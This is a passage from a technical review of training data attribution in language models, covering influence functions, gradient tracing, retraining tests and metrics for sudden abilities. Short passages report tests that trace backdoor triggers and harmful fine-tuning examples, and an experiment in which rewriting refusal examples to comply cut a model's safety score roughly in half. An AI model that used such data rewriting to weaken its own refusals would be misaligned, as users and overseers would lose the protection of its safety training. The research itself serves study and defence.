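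| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| Gradients without the division by length | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |

BM25 was about twice as good at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model about two and a half times as much. Better search for supporting text wouldn't close the gap in how much the passages changed the model. In a smaller experiment on Wikipedia sentences, training the model on sentences already known to state the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52 percent, compared with 0.90 percent for TrackStar's choices.

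The extra training step measures what a passage would add to a model that has finished training. A sentence that taught the model a fact early on might add little by then. The results suggest that this explains part of the gap. For facts the model already got right, TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect of the sentences that stated the fact (0.69 against 0.32 percent). For facts it got wrong, where it had more to learn, they had only about 1.3 times the effect (1.42 against 1.10 percent). The test also resembles what TrackStar computes, since both concern the effect of a small step along a passage's gradient.

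The two kinds of attribution agreed more with larger models and more training, as TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that stated the fact. But even for the largest model, many of the top passages mentioned only one of the names involved, or part of a name.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with a similar test in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained a small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and traced whole sentences it had generated. One training step on BM25's top passage changed the probability of the sentence by 159 percent on average, compared with 3.9 percent for TrackStar's top passage and 1.6 percent for a random one.

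Several differences could explain this. A generated sentence gives BM25 many more words to match than a one-word answer does. Berdoz and colleagues also counted decreases in probability as influence, used TrackStar without its correction for the test prompts, and had only 25 sentences. Lexical search has also beaten gradient scores on a controlled benchmark, so the advantage Chang and colleagues found for gradients doesn't hold in general.

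Berdoz and colleagues propose training one copy of the model towards a generated sentence and another away from it, then looking for the training passages whose loss differs most between the copies. They compared this method with others by retraining a model of literary texts without the passages each method had selected for four generated sentences. Removing the passages their method selected raised the loss most. The test covered only four sentences, but it gives direct evidence of how the model would have differed without those passages.

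### Whether the methods agree

The choice of method would matter less if different methods gave similar rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods from four families: those that use gradients, the model's internal states, separate models that represent the meaning of texts, or shared words. The study applied them to seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five sets of data.

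Methods from different families mostly disagreed. In one test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family. For methods from different families, it passed 65 percent only when word-based methods were paired with the separate text models. Results were similar for every model.

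Even gradient-based methods agreed on some measures and not on others. Simple gradient similarity predicted well which of two documents an influence function would score higher, but the correlation between the two methods' rankings of all the documents was negligible.

Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents that each method treated as similar. BM25 often matched stock phrases from the templates used to write the training data. The methods based on gradients and internal states sometimes grouped examples on unrelated topics by the intended behaviour, such as refusing an unsafe request or admitting that information was missing. The researchers conclude that shared words may be a weak basis for attribution when training teaches a kind of behaviour.

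The study covers fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples, and the methods could agree more or less for pretraining. It also included no retraining to test which family of methods was right. But two uncorrelated rankings can't both be close to the true order of effects, so a ranking from one method alone is weak evidence of which examples mattered.

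### Models that cite their training documents

Another approach is to train the model to cite its sources. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, inserted an identifier into the text of each training document. They then trained the model to answer questions and cite the identifier of a supporting document, using examples from only half of the documents. They tested whether it could also cite the other half, for which it had seen no such examples.

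The corpus was 100,000 invented documents about fictitious people, and the model had 1.1 billion parameters. When the model's answer was right, its first citation was also right 47.3 percent of the time. Citation worked when the document's identifier followed every sentence, which made the corpus about 80 percent longer. A single identifier at the end of each document didn't work unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. When the identifiers were random numbers instead of fragments of people's surnames, the first citation was right 39.8 percent of the time.

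Each fact appeared in only one original document, so the model had learned each answer from the same document that supported it. In an ordinary corpus, a model trained this way could cite a page that states a fact even if it had learned the fact mainly from other pages. The method also needs examples of correct citations, and nobody knows what the correct citation for a general ability would be.

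### Abilities with no text to match

Few-shot learning is much harder to trace than a fact. For the translation prompt that began "bread → pain", a capable model answers "eau". OLMoTrace would search for "eau" and retrieve ten of the many documents that contain it, some of which may have helped teach the model the word. But a model told directly to translate "water" into French would also write "eau", and the search would find the same matches. The answer doesn't show that the model worked out the task from two examples.

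The difference is even clearer with the repeated sequences of random tokens that Olsson and colleagues used to identify induction heads. A long random sequence almost certainly doesn't appear in the corpus, so an exact search can find only fragments of it. The model can still continue the sequence when it repeats.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions and found that 86 percent of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation, and about 1 percent in its decision. The decision is presumably only a few words long, so its small share is unsurprising, but that leaves almost no matching text for the part of the answer that most needed explaining.

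Gradient methods don't need matching words, so they can score documents for a few-shot answer as easily as for a fact. But the score for "eau" combines knowing the French word with recognising the task. TrackStar's correction for the test prompts makes this worse by reducing the weight of whatever the prompts have in common. The correction ranks passages about a particular fact above passages that only help with the format of the task, which improved TrackStar's results on facts. In few-shot learning, the prompts have the ability itself in common, so the same correction could hide the documents that matter most.

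Text that influences a general ability may not look like an example of it. In experiments on grammar, most of the influential sentences aren't direct examples of the rule in question. A search can still help researchers who have a specific hypothesis about the form of the text. If they suspect that bilingual word lists are a source of few-shot translation, they can search for pages laid out that way, remove them, and train a new model on the rest.

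## Influence functions and why they are fragile in large models

Gradient methods such as TrackStar are closely related to the influence function, a formula that estimates, without retraining the model, how removing a training example would change it. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on a fitted model, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The formula is exact for an infinitely small change to a simple model, but researchers disagree about what it measures in a large one.

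### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training finds the parameters w* that minimise the average loss over n examples:

J(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

Here ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i. Now give one example, m, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(w) + ε ℓₘ(w) instead. Call the new minimiser w(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇J(w(ε)) + ε ∇ℓₘ(w(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

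H · dw/dε + ∇ℓₘ(w*) = 0, and therefore dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ(w*)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss curves around w*. Let f(w) be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log probability of "eau" after the translation prompt. By the chain rule, the influence of example m on f is

df/dε = −∇f(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ(w*)

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in f is this influence multiplied by −1/n.

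The training gradient, ∇ℓₘ, measures how strongly example m pulls on each parameter. The query gradient, ∇f, measures how much moving each parameter would change the behaviour. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a movement. The same pull moves the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is almost flat, but hardly at all where the loss curves steeply, because there the rest of the data holds them in place.

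For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, and always predicts that number. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and its loss on a number x is (w − x)². The best w is the mean, 3. The gradient for the example 6 is 2(3 − 6) = −6 and the curvature is 2, so dw/dε = −(−6)/2 = 3. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts that w would fall by 0.75, to 2.25. Retraining on the other three numbers would actually lower w to their mean, 2.

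Let f be the loss on a new number, 5. The query gradient is 2(3 − 5) = −4 and the influence is −(−4)(1/2)(−6) = −12, so extra weight on the 6 lowers the loss on the 5. The predicted rise in that loss from removing the 6 is 12/4 = 3, but the actual rise is 5, from 4 to 9. The formula works well when one example is a tiny part of the data. If the data contain 100 copies of each number, the predicted rise from removing a single 6 is 0.0300 and the true rise is 0.0301.

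A researcher can multiply the query gradient by the inverse Hessian once and compare the result with the gradient of every training document. This takes far less compute than a new training run for each document. But for a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion billion entries, so it is too large to store or invert.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation of influence functions needs a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A large network has many different sets of parameters with similarly low loss. The loss is flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. A model retrained without a document may also settle in a different region of low loss for reasons unrelated to that document.

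Training must also have reached the minimum, because the derivation starts from a gradient of zero. Developers usually pretrain a large model for about one epoch, a single pass through the corpus, and stop while the loss is still falling. Away from a minimum, the loss can curve downwards in some directions, and along those directions the formula predicts a parameter change with the wrong sign.

The change to the training data also has to be small. One document in billions is a small change, but a whole category of text isn't. An ability that a model either has or lacks may not respond smoothly to either change.

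Finally, the formula doesn't account for the order of the data, since J is a sum and is the same in any order. In a single epoch, the model trains on most documents only once, at a particular step and learning rate, and the formula includes neither.

Researchers address the first two problems by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, G, a related matrix that has no negative curvature. They also add a positive constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The resulting matrix always has an inverse, but it's no longer obvious what the formula estimates.

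### Tests against retraining

Koh and Liang showed that influence estimates could match retraining in a deep network with only 2,600 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) repeated the comparison on a range of larger networks.

In "Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile," Basu, Pope and Feizi began with a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell as they added layers. The loss curved more sharply in deeper networks, which makes a straight-line estimate less accurate.

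On images of handwritten digits, the correlation for the hardest test image was 0.87 in the 2,600-parameter network but only 0.22 in ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, did not reliably improve the correlation. On a set of small colour photographs, three of the five networks had higher correlations for the hardest test image without it. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also reports that such penalties don't make the estimates robust in every case.

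For ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. However, the retraining in this test was unreliable. To save time, Basu and colleagues trained the finished model a little further without one photograph. When they trained it further with all the photographs, the loss on one of their two test images still fell by 0.68. They suggested measuring the effects of groups of examples instead of single examples.

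### A different quantity

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the finished parameters. The formula describes small movements around the finished parameters, while a network retrained from scratch can end up somewhere else.
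- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as penalising the parameters for moving away from their current values.
- The non-convergence gap arises because training stopped early. If it continues without the example, much of the change comes from the extra training.
- The linearisation error comes from approximating a curve by a straight line.
- The solver error comes from computing the product with the inverse Hessian only roughly.

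They measured each part for regression, image and language models. The three gaps were consistently larger than the two errors. In the small transformer they trained on text, the non-convergence gap was the largest, which is a bad sign for pretraining. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with network depth.

If the errors are small, the estimates must be close to something. Bae and colleagues identified it as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Imagine taking a finished model and adjusting it to do slightly worse on one training document. Two penalties restrict the adjustment: the model's predictions on the rest of the training data must stay close to what they were, and so must its parameters. The PBRF describes the adjusted model. With wˢ for the finished parameters, it minimises

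(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(w, wˢ) + ε ℓₘ(w) + (λ/2) ‖w − wˢ‖²

where a negative ε reduces the document's weight. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the predictions on example i have moved. In a language model, it amounts to treating the finished model's own predictions as the right answers. Because wˢ minimises this expression when ε is 0, it no longer matters that training stopped early. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the patched formula, with G + λI in place of H, is exactly the influence function for this quantity.

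The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and three measured quantities. In each case the researchers removed single images of handwritten digits and recorded the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
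| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile, and that the estimates accurately approximate a different quantity, the PBRF. They show that the PBRF is good enough for some practical purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is much less suitable for tracing the origin of an ability, because it starts from a model that already has the ability and holds nearly all its predictions in place. It does not measure whether a model trained without the document would have developed the ability, and the table suggests that the estimates contain almost no information about this for single examples.

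### Scaling up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to had 300 million parameters. The usual algorithm, LiSSA, approximates the inverse-Hessian-vector product iteratively and can need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues replaced LiSSA with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC).

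EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and ignores curvature that involves two layers at once. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's outputs. The layer's curvature then splits into two much smaller matrices:

G ≈ A ⊗ S, with inverse A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹

A summarises the incoming signals, S summarises the output gradients, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while A and S have a million each. The "eigenvalue correction" then re-estimates the curvature along each direction that A and S define.

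The results were about as accurate as LiSSA's and came much faster. But accuracy here meant agreement with the PBRF, not with retraining, which would have taken an infeasible amount of compute at this size.

The tail of the influence scores roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in score makes scores rarer by the same factor. This is compatible with the finding that each response drew on a great many sequences. For example, if scores ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, the top sequence in a million scores about a thousand times as much as the lowest but supplies only about 0.05 percent of the total influence. The top 1 percent of sequences supply 10 percent. A list of the highest-scoring sequences can therefore look striking and still leave out most of the influence.

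The scores were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. A training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero.

Two limitations matter especially for in-context learning. Grosse and colleagues counted influence only through the parameters of the model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. Induction heads are attention heads, so the scores leave out any influence a document had by shaping the attention parameters. The researchers also expect influence functions to miss abrupt, nonlinear developments in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. An induction head and the earlier head it relies on form such a circuit. The study is therefore better evidence about which texts reinforce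 a response in a finished model than about which texts first gave the model an ability.

### "Do influence functions work on large language models?"

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that they mostly don't. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, by training a small set of added parameters. They then checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was of the kind they expected.

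One test mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and traced the model's harmful answers back to the training data. In a second test, the model learned to name the emotion in a sentence, transform sentences grammatically, or solve arithmetic problems, and the training example ranked most influential was supposed to belong to the same category as the test question. The last test used backdoor triggers, which are phrases that training had linked to a particular response. DataInf, in the table below, is a fast approximation to the influence function. The simplest method leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly. Representation similarity doesn't use gradients, and instead finds examples that produce similar internal states in the model.

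| Test on Llama 2 | No Hessian | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 harmful, 230 harmless | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, 5 categories | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammar, 10 categories | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, 10 categories | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| One backdoor trigger | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
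| Five backdoor triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

Of the 250 examples, 20 were harmful, so random selection would succeed 8 percent of the time. None of the gradient methods beat that rate on Llama 2. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence itself. They argue that influence measures changes in parameters, which needn't correspond to changes in behaviour.

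One objection to these tests is that their expected answers are assumptions. An example from the same category needn't have the largest effect, and using similarity as the standard obviously favours methods that look for similar examples. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that it is often unclear how tests of this kind relate to the results of retraining. The objection is fair for the emotion and grammar tests but weaker for the harmful examples, because Li and colleagues trained models with and without them. Harmful requests succeeded about 90 percent of the time after training on the mixture, and 0.5 percent of the time after training on harmless examples alone. As a group, the harmful examples clearly caused the behaviour, and the gradient methods still failed to find them.

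### Measuring accuracy by retraining

A more direct test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which the developers of TRAK introduced. Researchers draw random subsets S₁, S₂ and so on from the training data, often 100 subsets that each contain half the examples. They train models on every subset with several seeds and measure the behaviour f each time. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of its members. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results:

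LDS = rank correlation, over subsets j, between Σ τᵢ (for i in Sⱼ) and the average over s of f(Sⱼ, s)

Here τᵢ is the score of example i, s is the seed, and f(Sⱼ, s) is the behaviour of a model trained on Sⱼ with that seed. Researchers usually average the result over many test questions. If a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and their true order is 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8.

The LDS misses some cases that matter for emergent abilities. A random half of the corpus contains about half of every common kind of text, so the score doesn't measure the effect of removing one kind completely. In the corpus of ten interchangeable documents, any four of which are enough, every half contains five, so all the models acquire the ability and there are no differences between them to predict.

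Influence functions look considerably better by this measure. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) refined the EK-FAC estimate with a few hundred further steps, a procedure they call ASTRA. It reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged the scores over several seeds. For an image network, the averaged scores gave an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. They also found that directions with little curvature contain much of the useful information, and that stopping LiSSA early suppresses those directions.

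This reply supports part of the critique by confirming that errors in approximating the inverse Hessian did make influence estimates less accurate, but it also shows that better computation can recover some of that accuracy. Bae, Ng and colleagues had found solver error to be minor, but they measured distances between the outputs of models that differed by one example, while ASTRA was tested on ranking the effects of removing half the data. The largest improvements came on small models. The only language model in the comparison was a fine-tuned GPT-2, for which Wang and colleagues had to train 1,000 models to obtain the true effects.

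### Differentiating through the training run

Another approach drops the assumption of a minimum and follows the actual training steps. Suppose that example m appears in the batch at step k, with learning rate ηₖ and batch size B. Without it, the parameters after that step would differ by (ηₖ/B) ∇ℓₘ(wₖ). Under ordinary gradient descent, each later step t multiplies this difference by I − ηₜHₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian for that step's batch and I leaves a vector unchanged. After the last step, T − 1, the difference is approximately

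(I − ηH)ₜ₌T₋₁ ⋯ (I − ηH)ₜ₌k₊₁ · (ηₖ/B) ∇ℓₘ(wₖ)

With a single parameter, a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the difference an example made to the parameter shrinks to 0.8 of its size with each later step. After ten steps, 11 percent is left, compared with 99 percent if the curvature is 0.01. If the curvature is negative, the difference grows. This calculation, known as unrolling, accounts for when each example appeared in training and how long training continued afterwards.

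Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every step, which take far too much memory for a large model. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. With a single segment of K steps and learning rate η, the calculation reduces approximately to the damped influence function, with damping constant λ = 1/(ηK). Researchers otherwise choose λ by hand, but here it reflects how far training had progressed.

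With six checkpoints and three segments, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK and other methods on nearly every task. Its advantage was clearest in models trained for only three epochs on partly mislabelled data, and in models trained on one data set and then another. In the three-epoch models, influence functions did worse than a simpler method that adds up gradient products over several checkpoints. But the largest model tested had only 120 million parameters. The assumption of constant curvature within each segment also seems least safe when an ability forms abruptly, unless the segments around that moment are very short.

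When the researchers compared the full data set with data sets missing one example, the correlation dropped sharply for every method, including SOURCE. Noise in the retrained models may explain much of the drop. Either way, these methods' ability to predict the effects of large random subsets doesn't show that they can rank individual examples.

MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids SOURCE's approximations. With the seed fixed, the final model depends only on the weight given to each example. MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run to compute the metagradient, the exact rate at which f changes with each weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains how to use one metagradient to predict f for any subset, by adding up the rates for the missing examples and subtracting the total from the original value of f. These predictions have matched retraining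 almost perfectly.

However, only the derivative is exact. The predicted effect of removing training data is still a straight-line extrapolation, and each new query needs its own metagradient. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies MAGIC while an ability is forming, also reports a practical problem. The backward calculation carries one quantity through all the training steps without rescaling it, and over a full run that quantity grows too large for a computer to represent.

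### Where the remaining errors come from

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of methods that follow the training run. They removed an example from a single step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the true effect of the removal with the estimate.

One major source of error was using a formula for the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. An example's effect therefore persists in these averages as well as in the parameters. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW, which raised the rank correlation for GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For a Llama model with 1 billion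 parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Rounding and other hardware effects contributed comparatively little. In small image networks, the ranking of examples within a batch was almost perfect for batches a few steps before the end of training and much worse for batches from early in the run.

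This pattern is discouraging for attempts to attribute in-context learning to training documents. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, very early in a run of trillions. If the pattern holds in pretraining, the scores are least reliable for the documents the model was trained on as the heads formed. The analysis did not include MAGIC or any model above 1 billion parameters. Some other methods estimate influence separately at different stages of training, and others add second-order corrections for groups of examples.

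### Rewriting influential examples

Even an inaccurate score might help identify useful training examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning examples against 300 such questions, then selected the 2.5 percent that should strengthen abstention most and the 2.5 percent that should weaken it most.

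They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, changing only the selected examples by deleting them or doubling their weight. This is the closest practical equivalent of what the influence function describes. The effects were weak and inconsistent, no better than those of changing random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. When they tried other weights, the size of the effect didn't vary consistently with the size of the change.

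Rewriting worked much better. The researchers kept the question in each selected example and replaced the response. Abstention rose when the new responses abstained and fell when they attempted an answer. Both changes were substantially larger than when the researchers rewrote random examples.

They found a similar contrast for refusing harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter model originally scored 0.84 on one safety benchmark. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the score only to 0.83, while rewriting them to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.42. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63. On another benchmark, the choice of examples made little difference, with scores of 0.33 after rewriting the selected examples and 0.35 after rewriting random ones.

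These results complicate the critique by Li and colleagues. The scores did find examples relevant to the behaviour, and rewriting those examples had more effect than rewriting ones chosen in several other ways. But the influence function's literal prediction, that changing an example's weight will change the behaviour in proportion, failed. A rewritten example also teaches the model something that the original may never have taught it, so its effect shows that the example is a good place to intervene but not that the original text was responsible for the behaviour.

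Luo and colleagues expect rewriting to suit behaviours with a clear opposite, such as answering and abstaining, but few-shot learning has no opposite answer to substitute. The nearest equivalent would be to alter its suspected source in ordinary text, for example by shuffling the pairs in a bilingual list, which keeps the words but removes the pattern.

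## Measuring an ability that appears suddenly

An influence function estimates how a number f changes when one training document gets slightly more weight, and f has to vary smoothly with the model's parameters. Accuracy doesn't vary smoothly when a model answers a multiple-choice question with its most probable option, because it jumps between 0 and 1 where the right option ties with a wrong one, and has no gradient there. Now suppose the right option has a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.31. A tiny change in the parameters shifts both probabilities but leaves the answer wrong, so the gradient of accuracy is zero. The influence formula multiplies by this gradient, so every document in the corpus would get a score of zero.

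Averaging over a thousand questions doesn't help, because the average is still flat almost everywhere. Researchers therefore score documents against a smooth proxy for the ability, and the choice of proxy affects which documents look important.

### Smooth stand-ins

The usual stand-in for the ability is the average loss on the correct answers to a set of test prompts. Loss changes with every small change in the probability of those answers, so it can show progress before the model gets any of them right. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a comparison of 25 pretraining corpora in which likelihood-based measures made five benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable from 0.01 percent of the compute.

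Loss is more sensitive to changes in small probabilities than in large ones, though, because it is logarithmic. Suppose a test has two prompts, and the model gives the right answers probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01. One document would raise the first probability to 0.92, and another would raise the second to 0.015. The first document adds more to the average probability of a right answer, 0.01 compared with 0.0025. But the second lowers the average loss by 0.20, and the first by only 0.01. If the second prompt's most probable answer is still wrong, neither document changes accuracy.

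Loss also gives credit for teaching the form of an answer. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and a wrong one 0.20, and spreads the rest over words that aren't options at all. A document that makes the model name an option more often could double both probabilities. The loss on the right answer falls by 0.69, but the model still prefers the wrong answer by two to one. A logistic loss on the margin between the two answers avoids this:

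m = log p(right) − log p(wrong), with loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Here the margin m is −0.69 and the loss is 1.10 both before and after, so the document gets no credit. It deserves some only if the researcher counts following the format as part of the ability.

As a proxy for in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues used the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. If the losses are 2.6 and 3.0, this in-context learning score is −0.4. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra context. A document that improves the model's general vocabulary barely changes the score because it lowers both losses by similar amounts. One that strengthens copying from earlier text mainly lowers the later loss, which makes the score more negative.

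However, a document that makes early predictions worse also improves the score, so researchers need to check the two losses separately. The score also reflects every use of context, including staying on a page's topic. For the prompt that began "bread → pain", a more specific measure would be the loss on "eau" with the two demonstrations minus the loss without them. This difference would exclude much of the effect of knowing the French word.

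### A direction inside the model

Any single test answer contains incidental details, and documents can score highly for matching those. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer's loss with a measure of the model's internal state. At a given layer, this state is a long list of numbers, a. The researchers take a direction v that represents a behaviour, such as an "evil" persona, and set

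f(w) = v · a(x; w)

for a test input x. This number is large when the internal state points strongly along v. It is differentiable, so the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

Kowal and colleagues compared the two targets on a fine-tuned model's violent answer to a question about revenge. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The most influential groups of training examples concerned legal terms, tax relief and food when the ordinary target was used, but historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime when the direction was the target. On three of four fine-tuning data sets, scores from the two targets had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45.

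Kowal and colleagues then removed the top-ranked examples and fine-tuned the models again. In all four data sets, removing the examples picked by the direction-based ranking reduced the unwanted trait more. This is good evidence that the choice of target matters, but the fine-tuning sets were small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen harmful or faulty examples for half of the data.

To apply the method to few-shot learning, researchers would first have to find a suitable direction and show that it tracks the ability and not, say, the layout of the prompt. The same direction might not represent anything relevant at a checkpoint from before the ability formed.

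### Jumps made by the metric

The choice of measure also affects whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. In one example from Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Scores rose sharply above those sizes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that such jumps mostly come from the scoring. An arithmetic test usually gives credit only for an exact match, in which every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability pᴸ. For an answer of ten tokens:

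| Per-token accuracy | Expected number of correct tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 0.82 |

Per-token accuracy rises by less than a quarter, while exact match rises more than sevenfold. The researchers acknowledge that errors in real answers aren't independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

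The same arithmetic distorts attribution. The slope of p¹⁰ is 10p⁹, which is 1.3 at a per-token accuracy of 0.80 and 8.3 at 0.98. If a document raises per-token accuracy by 0.001, it therefore adds 0.0013 to exact match early in training, when accuracy is 0.80, and 0.0083 later, when accuracy is 0.98. The later document looks six times as important as an earlier one that improved per-token accuracy by the same amount.

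Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of its reported emergent abilities appeared under exact match or a multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the right option is the most probable. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

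Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved with model size even while accuracy stayed near chance. They considered the explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. But a threshold can produce a jump there too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with scale and a model passes only when the score exceeds a fixed level. The pass rate can then go straight from 0 to 1.

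### Jumps that remain

Later work has strengthened both sides. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that accuracy Q on twelve benchmarks followed a simple curve in training compute C:

−log Q = A / C^α

with A and α fitted for each benchmark. The fitted curves predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2 percentage points. However, the researchers fitted the curves only to models at least 5 points above chance, so the results say little about how an ability first appears.

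van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, studied models below that level by giving them help. Without help, their models scored close to zero on a set of school mathematics problems until training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. The researchers then put a worked solution in the prompt and hid a random half of its words. Now every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a thousandth as much, scored above 7 percent. With another kind of hint and no model above 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the unaided score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 percentage points. A forecast from the same models' unaided scores was 13 points too low.

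Researchers could similarly use the loss on a hinted prompt as a target for attribution before a model can do the task without hints. However, this would also favour documents that merely help the model use hints.

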